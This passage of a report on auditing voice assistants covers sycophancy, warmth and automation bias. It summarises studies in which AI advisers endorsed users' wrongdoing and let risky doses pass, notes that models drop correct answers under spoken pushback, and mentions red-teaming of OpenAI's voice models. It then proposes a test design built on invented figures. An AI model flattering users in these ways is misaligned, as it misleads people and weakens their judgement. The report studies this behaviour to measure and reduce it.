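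Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured how such replies affect their recipients. In the first, 804 people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The second repeated this with 801 people, some of whom were told that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

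The table gives the difference that agreement made, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI adviser (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
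| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the AI adviser that left them less willing to put things right. Participants who got the agreeing replies did not seem to realise that the AI was simply taking their side. They were about as likely as the others to describe it in terms such as "objective" and "fair", and users who think a flattering AI is impartial won't report it for flattery.

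The comparison probably overstates how much people reward agreement itself, because it included no neutral adviser. The only alternative was disapproval, and the disagreeing chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat people's conduct as morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may come from a dislike of being told off. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so the agreeing chatbot may sometimes have been right.

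Friendliness had much less effect. The first experiment also made some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The warm style made no detectable difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how they rated the quality of the reply or whether they would return. The only effect that survived correction for multiple tests was that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm. In text, then, what an assistant endorses seems to sway user ratings more than how kindly it writes. Nobody has repeated the experiment with speech.

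In the second experiment, people trusted the advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but the advice still influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. An auditor therefore can't conclude from low trust scores that users are safe from an assistant's influence.

#### Automated judges

Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge replies to thousands of other requests. Auditors increasingly need a tool like this, since no team can read every conversation. Checks against human annotators showed that GPT-4o could reliably tell explicit approval of a user's action from explicit disapproval. It could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, so the researchers excluded both from their main results. For the median model, that left 885 of 3,027 replies to general requests for advice (29%) and 1,432 of 6,560 replies to statements about harmful or dubious actions (22%)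 in the main results. AI still approved more often than people did when the researchers counted the excluded replies in other ways.

Still, the excluded replies are the ones an auditor of a voice assistant should worry about. Suppose a user says, "I'm taking four melatonin tablets tonight. When should I have them?" If the assistant replies "about an hour before bed," it goes along with the dose without mentioning it, so a judge that looks for explicit approval won't find any.

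A friendly voice can't affect a judge that reads text, but compliments in the wording might. An auditor can test this by giving the judge the same wrong answers in plain and friendly wording and comparing the marks.

### What a transcript leaves out

"Two tablets should be safe" sounds settled when said briskly, with the pitch falling at the end. With a pause before "should" and some stress on the word, it sounds like a guess, and the listener might check the label. The transcript is the same in both cases. The experiments with speech suggest that tone of voice matters. A confident tone improved people's impressions of cloned voices, and Zhang's listeners chose a false option much more often when they heard it in an authoritative voice. Two assistants with identical transcripts could therefore lead people to accept different numbers of errors.

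An auditor can measure whether a voice sounds too certain by asking listeners to rate how certain each answer sounds, from 0 to 100%, and comparing the ratings with how often the answers are right. The assistant from the start of the report is right 98% of the time about the weather and 70% of the time about drug interactions. If listeners rate its certainty at 95% on both subjects, its voice suits its weather forecasts but overstates its reliability on drug interactions by 25 points. An auditor who read only the transcripts could find the wrong answers about drug interactions, but couldn't tell that they sounded as certain as the forecasts.

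The source of a transcript also affects what an auditor can miss. Text that a language model sent to a speech program can't show that the program garbled the name of a drug, or that "fifteen milligrams" sounded like "fifty". Speech-recognition software works from the audio, but it may leave out hesitations or guess the word that makes most sense.

#### How OpenAI tests a voice product

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The new voice models OpenAI released for ChatGPT in July 2026 can listen and speak at the same time, and they murmur "mhmm" or "got it" to show that they are following. This creates a new problem for auditors, because a user who says "so I'll take two more" and hears "mhmm" may take it as permission, even though the assistant has stated nothing for a marker to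 check against an answer key.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a report on the models' safety tests, covers two sets of tests for disallowed content. One uses recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and the other uses speech that OpenAI generated to test rare and difficult cases. OpenAI chose cases that its older voice models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the new models fail in ordinary use. The new models mostly matched or beat the old ones, but the larger model's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop that OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. People inside and outside the company also tried to make the models misbehave in areas including self-harm, impersonation, scams and manipulation.

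For the tests with real recordings, OpenAI transcribed the users' speech, generated a reply and checked whether the reply was safe. If the model worked only from the transcript, the test would miss the sadness or slurring in a person's voice. OpenAI's description of its tests doesn't mention sycophancy, or whether a reply sounds more certain than it should. The launch announcement lists psychosis and mania as a test area, which is probably the closest match, since a model that agrees with everything could do great harm there.

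OpenAI tested ability and likeability separately. The larger model did much better than its predecessor on difficult science questions. In conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred both new models to the old one in a comparison that covered how natural the conversation felt and how well it flowed. Neither result shows whether a more pleasant conversation makes people accept more of the errors the model still makes. To find out, OpenAI would need to plant known errors in conversations with both generations of the model and count how many people believe them.

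That test is hard for outsiders to run because the voice model passes harder questions to another model in the background. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 for this at launch and said it would keep replacing it with newer models. Paying users can also choose how long the system thinks. An auditor therefore has to record the date and settings of each test, and repeat the test when the background model changes.

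### Do professionals resist charm?

An auditor of an AI product might hope that training and experience protect against the influence of a friendly voice. Financial auditors are a good test of this because their professional standards require them to stay sceptical whatever they believe about a manager's honesty, and researchers have studied how they react to likeable clients.

In *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, 140 auditors, from junior staff to partners, watched a video of a company's finance chief. In the opening scene he was either pleasant and considerate or rude and abrasive. The rest of the video was the same for everyone and included seven statements suggesting a moderate risk of fraud. The auditors then rated the likelihood of fraud from 1 to 11. Some knew beforehand that they would have to explain their rating. Auditors counted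 as experienced if they had ever been directly involved in judging whether a firm's accounts were fraudulent.

| Auditors | Knew they would have to explain | Likeable client | Dislikeable client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | No | 7.16 | 8.33 |
| Inexperienced | Yes | 6.65 | 8.42 |
| Experienced | No | 7.22 | 8.23 |
| Experienced | Yes | 8.07 | 8.07 |

Three of the four groups of auditors saw less risk of fraud when the client was likeable, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The difference disappeared only among auditors who were both experienced and aware that they would have to justify themselves.

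That last result is encouraging but fragile. It comes from only 29 people, so a real gap of about 0.8 points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The test of whether experience and the need to explain work together gave p = 0.047, but the researchers had halved their p-values because they had predicted the direction of the effect. The usual method gives about 0.09, which is not significant. The overall effect of likeability is much stronger and doesn't depend on the halving.

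Charm affected some kinds of evidence more than others. After giving their overall rating, the auditors rated ten more statements by the client. When he claimed that the management team had kept up the share price without aggressive accounting, inexperienced auditors were more suspicious if he was rude (7.74) than if he was pleasant (5.65). When he mentioned tough competition in his industry, his manner made almost no difference (8.47 against 8.38). Likeability seems to matter most when the evidence concerns someone's character or motives. If that holds for voice assistants, an auditor's ratings of honesty or caring will be less reliable than ratings of whether a dose was right.

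A friendly manner may also reduce checking. Of these studies, *A Live Simulation-Based Investigation* (Trompeter, Eutsler and Norris, 2018) comes closest to measuring verification. In it, 49 people interviewed an actor who played a company's financial controller. Those who met a friendly controller were less likely than those who met an intimidating one to classify questionable payments as breaches of the company's controls, and less likely to recommend a more intensive follow-up. The effect was strongest in people with a less sceptical disposition.

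Cianci, Kuselias and colleagues found something like a halo effect among 92 audit seniors, who were less likely to see an unlikeable client as competent. This made their judgements more cautious, but only when the client's audit committee (the part of the board that oversees the accounts) was weak.

Deliberate charm is less reliable. *The Effects of Ingratiation and Client Incentive on Auditor Judgment* (Robertson, 2010) found that auditors were less willing to go along with ingratiating clients who had a strong incentive to influence them than with those who had little. *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust* (Messier, Robertson and Simon, 2015) found that ingratiation added only marginally to junior auditors' trust, and only after the client's manager had given way on a disputed correction to the accounts. The concession itself raised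 trust more and led the auditors to propose smaller corrections in total. A voice assistant that readily admits a small mistake might win trust in the same way, whether or not its other answers deserve it.

#### How far the comparison goes

These experiments mostly compare a pleasant client with an unpleasant one, so they can't show whether charm lowers suspicion or rudeness raises it. The fraud case had no right answer, so we know the client's manner changed the ratings but not which ratings were more accurate. The rude client also complained about the audit process, which an auditor might reasonably hold against him. In a pretest, students rated the two versions of the client about equally honest, which makes the complaints less likely to explain the gap in ratings.

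A financial auditor has to judge whether a person is lying, and the person's manner can feel relevant to that. Someone who audits a voice assistant can mostly avoid judging its character by asking it questions with known answers. The two jobs are most alike when the auditor chats with the assistant for an hour and writes up an overall impression.

*Client Likeability in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* (2018) reports that a prompt to "consider the opposite" reduced inexperienced auditors' bias toward likeable clients, while requiring them to explain their judgments did not. A reviewer of a voice assistant could take a similar precaution by writing down how an answer might be wrong before deciding that it is right.

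### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, already addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Providers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of this bias. The article mentions in particular systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

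The article is unlikely to help the listener with the melatonin question. A general home voice assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and the duty concerns people assigned to oversee a system, such as hospital or bank staff, rather than its ordinary users. The article doesn't mention tone of voice. Awareness may also be a weak defence against a friendly manner if, as Yazan and colleagues believe, warmth can influence people without their noticing.

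Professional overseers can show automation bias even with a tool as simple as a checklist. In *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, experienced auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged aggressive financial reporting more leniently when they used a disclosure checklist. The effect was stronger for auditors hired by the company's management than for those hired by an independent audit committee. If the same is true of AI audits, a standard list of tests could make auditors more lenient towards a voice assistant, especially when the company that built it hired them.

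## A worked test of one voice assistant

Suppose a company sells a voice assistant that answers questions about common medicines. It wants to release a friendlier version with a warmer voice and a language model it has trained to be warm. To separate the effect of the voice from that of the model, the test below uses all four combinations of voice (neutral or warm) and model (original or warmth-trained).

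### Running the test

1. Build both voices from the same speakers, and confirm that listeners hear a difference in warmth but not in competence.
2. Ask both models the same questions aloud, transcribe the replies and mark them against an answer key. About 200 questions are enough to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 20%.
3. Choose 12 questions for the listening test. Prepare a right and a wrong answer to each, taking the wrong ones from mistakes the models made in step 2. Have each model rewrite all 24 answers in its usual style, and check that no facts have changed.
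4. Assign each participant at random to one of the four combinations. Nobody should hear both voices, because the comparison could change how able each one seems.
5. For each participant, pick six of the 12 questions at random to get the wrong answer.
6. Let participants check the answers however they like. Log the pages they open, and film whether they read the packet on the table. After each question, record what they would do and ask them to repeat what the assistant said.
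7. Ask for ratings of warmth, competence and trust only after the last question. Then tell participants which answers were wrong before they leave.

The questions in step 2 should be spoken because, as Yao and colleagues found, users can persuade a model to abandon a right answer more easily by speaking than by typing.

Step 5 prevents one voice from getting the more convincing mistakes by chance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of the reasoning that language models give with their answers, takes a similar precaution with tone. It assigns hedged, neutral or confident wording at random, whether or not the reasoning contains an error, and checks that the edits haven't changed other features such as length.

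Much of the test's design comes from Yazan and colleagues, who also asked participants after each question which answer the chatbot had given. This check matters even more with speech, because without it, someone who misheard a dose and rejected it would seem to have caught an error.

The ratings come last because a question about trust could prompt people to check. But the ratings will then partly reflect errors that people noticed during the test, so a tester can't treat them as attitudes participants held beforehand.

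### Accepted errors per 100 answers

The two parts of the test combine in one formula:

accepted errors = error rate × (1 − share of wrong answers caught)

The error rate comes from step 2, and the share of errors caught comes from the listening test. A wrong answer counts as caught if the listener doesn't accept it, whether or not they checked it. The number of errors accepted in the listening test would be misleading on its own, because half the answers in the test are wrong, far more than in the real product.

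All the figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the warmth-trained model makes twice as many errors as the original and that its wording doesn't affect how many of those errors listeners catch.

| Version | Wrong answers per 100 | Share caught | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, neutral voice | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Original model, warm voice | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
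| Warmth-trained model, neutral voice | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Warmth-trained model, warm voice | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Original model, warm voice that sounds less able | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Warmth-trained model, warm voice that sounds less able | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |

Changing only the voice adds one accepted error, and changing only the model adds five. Changing both adds seven rather than six, because the warm voice makes listeners miss an extra tenth of the wrong answers, and the less accurate model gives 20 wrong answers instead of 10. The same voice therefore does more harm with a less accurate model.

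The last two rows assume that the warm voice makes listeners doubt the assistant's competence, as the compensation effect predicts. With the original model, the friendlier product would then be safer than the one on sale. With the warmth-trained model, listeners would still accept eight errors instead of five, because their doubt would not fully offset the model's additional mistakes.

Every error counts equally in these totals, however serious it is. Before the test, a pharmacist should mark the wrong answers that could injure someone, so that the tester can repeat the calculation for those alone.

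### Why complaint counts mislead

Suppose users report one in ten of the errors they catch. Over 10,000 answers from the original model, they would catch 500 errors and make 50 complaints with the neutral voice. With the warm voice, they would catch 400 errors and make 40 complaints. The model is equally accurate with either voice, and users would accept 600 errors with the warm voice instead of 500, but the one-fifth drop in complaints would look like an improvement.

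Friendliness might also make people less willing to complain about the errors they do catch. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. If users of the warm voice reported only 8% of the errors they caught, complaints would fall to 32.

A log of checks will show the problem only if fewer listeners check. If just as many check but then side with the assistant, they will accept more errors while complaints, checks and probably ratings all look normal. The product then meets the working definition of an interface too agreeable to be audited.

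Complaints can also mislead when they rise. With both changes, they would rise from 50 to 80, and someone would probably investigate, but that 60% increase would understate the 140% increase in accepted errors. If the original model had the warm voice that sounds less able, complaints would rise from 50 to 60 even though users accepted fewer errors, so a company that judged by complaints might withdraw the safest version in the table.

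The remedy is to repeat step 2 after every update. If complaints per answer fall while the error rate stays the same, users are either catching fewer errors or reporting fewer of those they catch.

### How many listeners the test needs

A tester who wants to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 40% can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It gives the number of wrong answers that each group must hear:

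*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level). The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as expected (the power). The result is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 wrong answers per group.

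That number is right only if every response is independent, but six responses from one person are not, because a sceptic tends to reject most of the wrong answers and a trusting person tends to accept most of them. If responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the tester has to multiply the sample by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.5. At six answers per person, each group then needs 385 × 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 161 people, for a total of 644 across all four groups.

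Adding questions reduces the required sample size less than one might expect. With 12 wrong answers per person instead of six, the test would still need about 138 people per group, and no number of questions could bring that below about 116. Detecting smaller effects requires more people, and distinguishing 50% from 45% would take about 650 per group.

The assumed correlation of 0.3 is reasonable. The differences between people that Yazan and colleagues report imply a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 for agreeing with wrong answers, depending on the scale used. Their analysis allowed for differences in trust and familiarity, so the raw figure could be higher. For opening ordinary websites, their results imply a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.9, because most people checked everything or nothing. A tester trying to detect a fall in checking from 50% to 40% would therefore need about 290 to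 350 people per group.

Even a test of this size gives only a rough total for accepted errors. With 161 people, a catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 200 questions, an error rate of 10% has a margin of about 4 points. The true baseline could therefore be from about three to seven accepted errors per 100 answers. The comparison between voices is more reliable because both use the same model, so the error rate cancels out. If listeners accept 60% of wrong answers from one voice and 50% from the other, the first leads to a fifth more accepted errors whatever the error rate is.

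### How the test can go wrong

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The voices differ too little in warmth, or also differ in competence | Separate raters score them before the test | Rebuild the voices |
| One speaker's quirks cause the result | The effect appears with one speaker but not the others | Record more speakers |
| Participants realise that many answers are wrong | They catch more errors late in the session than early on | Add right answers, and compare the groups on the first few questions |
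| A wrong answer is too obvious or too convincing | Nearly everyone catches it, or nobody does | Replace the question after a pilot |
| Listeners mishear the answer | They can't repeat it correctly | Analyse those responses separately |
| The log misses some checks | Participants report more checks than it contains | Film the session or log a second device |
| Observation makes people more careful | They check far more than ordinary users do | Run part of the test in people's homes |
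| One group loses more participants | The groups end up with different sizes or different kinds of people | Find out who left and why |

For the text experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, while 114 worked without it. Those 114 gave the same answers as the search engine 58.4% of the time without seeing them, so people can agree with an assistant without being influenced by it. To measure how much of the error comes from the assistant, a tester should add a group that works without one.

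The same experiment shows the limits of both logs and questionnaires. Participants clicked a link in roughly a third of the answers, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have exaggerated. Others had read only the titles of the links, and one assumed an answer was right if the title agreed with it.

Two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggest how much being observed can affect whether people click on sources. The click rate was 63.8% among 16 people who described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT, and 25.8% in an online experiment with 308 people. The tasks also differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap.

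The online experiment deliberately used questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. As a result, participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones (78.2% against 67.2%). A test with only such questions would exaggerate how many errors people accept in everyday use.

Answer keys can also go out of date. Yazan and colleagues asked, for example, which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment but became Guyana soon afterwards, when the underlying sources changed. A tester should recheck the key on the last day of the test, especially for questions about medicines, since official advice on doses can change.

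The tester should also report how often listeners reject right answers, to show whether a warm voice makes people more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Choosing a remedy

If step 2 shows that the warmth-trained model makes more errors, the company should repair or replace the model before changing the voice. With 20 wrong answers per 100, listeners would have to catch 75% of them to bring accepted errors back to five. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, even people who worked without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, got only 64.7% right on the questions that the AI answered wrongly. A better voice or a warning is therefore unlikely to get listeners to catch 75% of the errors.

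If many errors arise because the assistant misunderstands the question, it can repeat the question before answering. Bickmore et al. (2021) recommend that designers consider providing this kind of feedback, along with disclaimers, when users ask for medical advice.

If the model is as accurate as before but listeners catch fewer errors, the company has to change how the assistant delivers its answers. If people are checking less, showing sources on a screen makes checking easier. If they check and still side with the assistant, it is more promising to have the assistant say when it is unsure or to give it a plainer voice. The evidence for all these remedies comes mainly from text.

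#### Spoken uncertainty

Kim and colleagues had their search engine begin half its answers, chosen at random, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Participants who saw these phrases caught 47.8% of all wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in a group that saw none. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" raised the figure to only 40.1%.

If first-person doubt worked as well in speech, it could raise the catch rate for the friendliest product in the table from 40% to about 55%. Accepted errors would fall from 12 to 9, still well above the original five.

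On average, people in the first-person group also caught more of the wrong answers that came without any expression of doubt, 43.6% compared with 33.0% in the comparison group. Occasional doubt may have made them more careful in general. This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. There is still a risk that people will take answers without an expression of doubt as certain, and one participant did assume that the AI was usually right when it sounded confident.

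When an assistant expresses doubt, people reject more of its right answers. In the group that saw impersonal phrases, people accepted 94.8% of right answers without the phrase and 83.1% with it. They caught 32.8% of wrong answers without it and 48.0% with it. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time added the phrase to every answer, then for every 100 answers its users would reject about 10.5 more right ones and catch about 1.5 more wrong ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about a dangerous dose, but not for questions about when the pharmacy opens.

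An assistant therefore needs to express doubt mostly when its answers are likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which language models' expressions of doubt were a poor guide to their accuracy. Today's models may do better, and the transcripts from step 2 will show how often a particular assistant expresses doubt about right answers and about wrong ones.

First-person doubt also lowered people's interest in using the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but it didn't significantly change their beliefs about how trustworthy the system was. A company that tracks how many users return might therefore remove a phrase that was protecting those users.

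It is less clear whether people check answers more when the assistant expresses doubt. In the first-person group, people reported searching online for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others, but they didn't click on the system's own links any more often. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found a much larger effect in a pilot study, where "I'm not sure" raised the rate of opening a source from 30% to 70%. But the pilot had only six participants, who were not allowed to search elsewhere. When the source was irrelevant to the answer, doubt lowered acceptance only from 60% to 50%.

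Research on human speakers gives some reason to expect that listeners would take an assistant's spoken doubt into account. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes a study in which listeners rated statements such as "I think it was a mug" as less certain, and their ratings were related to how unsure the speakers had been. In another study, listeners were less likely to pass on a hedged detail but more likely to remember it. Someone who remembers a doubtful dose can at least look it up later. But a synthetic voice might say "I'm not sure" so smoothly that listeners miss the doubt, so the tester should try the phrase in the tone the product will use.

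#### Notices about limitations

The simplest remedy is a standard notice that the assistant can make mistakes. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared such disclaimers with an authoritative style. According to the summary by Degachi and colleagues, the disclaimers did not change users' trust, but how assertively the agent expressed itself could help users trust it as much as it deserved. For a company whose assistant sounds overconfident, changing that manner is probably more important than adding a notice.

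A notice may still help. First-person doubt made people more accurate without changing their beliefs about the system, so a notice could also change what people do without changing how much they say they trust it. A tester can check this by adding the notice to one version and comparing how many errors users accept with and without it.

A notice before every spoken answer would also annoy people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared how people judged the same replies in text and in speech. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one reply gave three. People who read that reply preferred it, and one praised its interesting facts, but someone who heard it complained that it had gone off course. Listeners have to wait through a standard warning that readers could skip, so it makes sense to save spoken warnings for answers that could do harm.

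#### Sources sent to a screen

An assistant can say that it has sent the dosing instructions to the listener's phone. The best evidence for this approach comes from an online experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional AI system. Adding three links to a bare wrong answer reduced agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, the links reduced agreement less, from 82.8% to 76.9%. Explanations alone increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so a friendly assistant that explains its reasoning at length may make its errors harder to catch.

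A 10-point improvement would undo the warm voice's effect in the invented example, where the catch rate fell from 50% to 40%. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the system was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't open any and 19.5% when there were no links. By a rough calculation, nearly half of the improvement came from people who opened nothing. Some of them may have learned something from the web addresses, which a listener won't see if the phone is in another room.

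Links can also make people more confident when they shouldn't be. Participants who got a bare wrong answer from the assistant were more confident in their own answer when the assistant included links (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without links). The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Irrelevant or broken links might reassure people without helping them correct the error.

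Sending the text of the answer as well would let people look back at it and could help them notice contradictions. One wrong answer in the experiment was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that contained contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. Only three answers contained contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to those particular questions.

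Naming the source aloud is another option, but it may make the assistant seem less competent. Degachi and colleagues cite a study in which people were less likely to describe an agent as competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital. This effect could help if listeners had been overestimating the assistant, but it could be harmful if it led them to ignore good advice.

#### A plainer voice for factual answers

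A company could keep the warm voice for greetings and small talk and use a neutral one for doses. The case for this is mostly indirect. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) cites earlier research in which people put more trust in conversational agents, avatars and robots that seemed more human. If a warm voice gains trust partly by sounding human, a neutral one should gain less unwarranted trust.

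The neutral voice must not sound commanding, since an authoritative voice misled listeners more than a friendly one did in Zhang and colleagues' study. Switching voices mid-conversation also invites the comparison that step 4 was designed to avoid. Listeners might think the change of tone means the serious part has begun, and believe the dose more readily than if the warm voice had read it.

The tester should therefore add the mixed version as a fifth group of 161 people. The mixed version would pass if listeners again caught about half of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.
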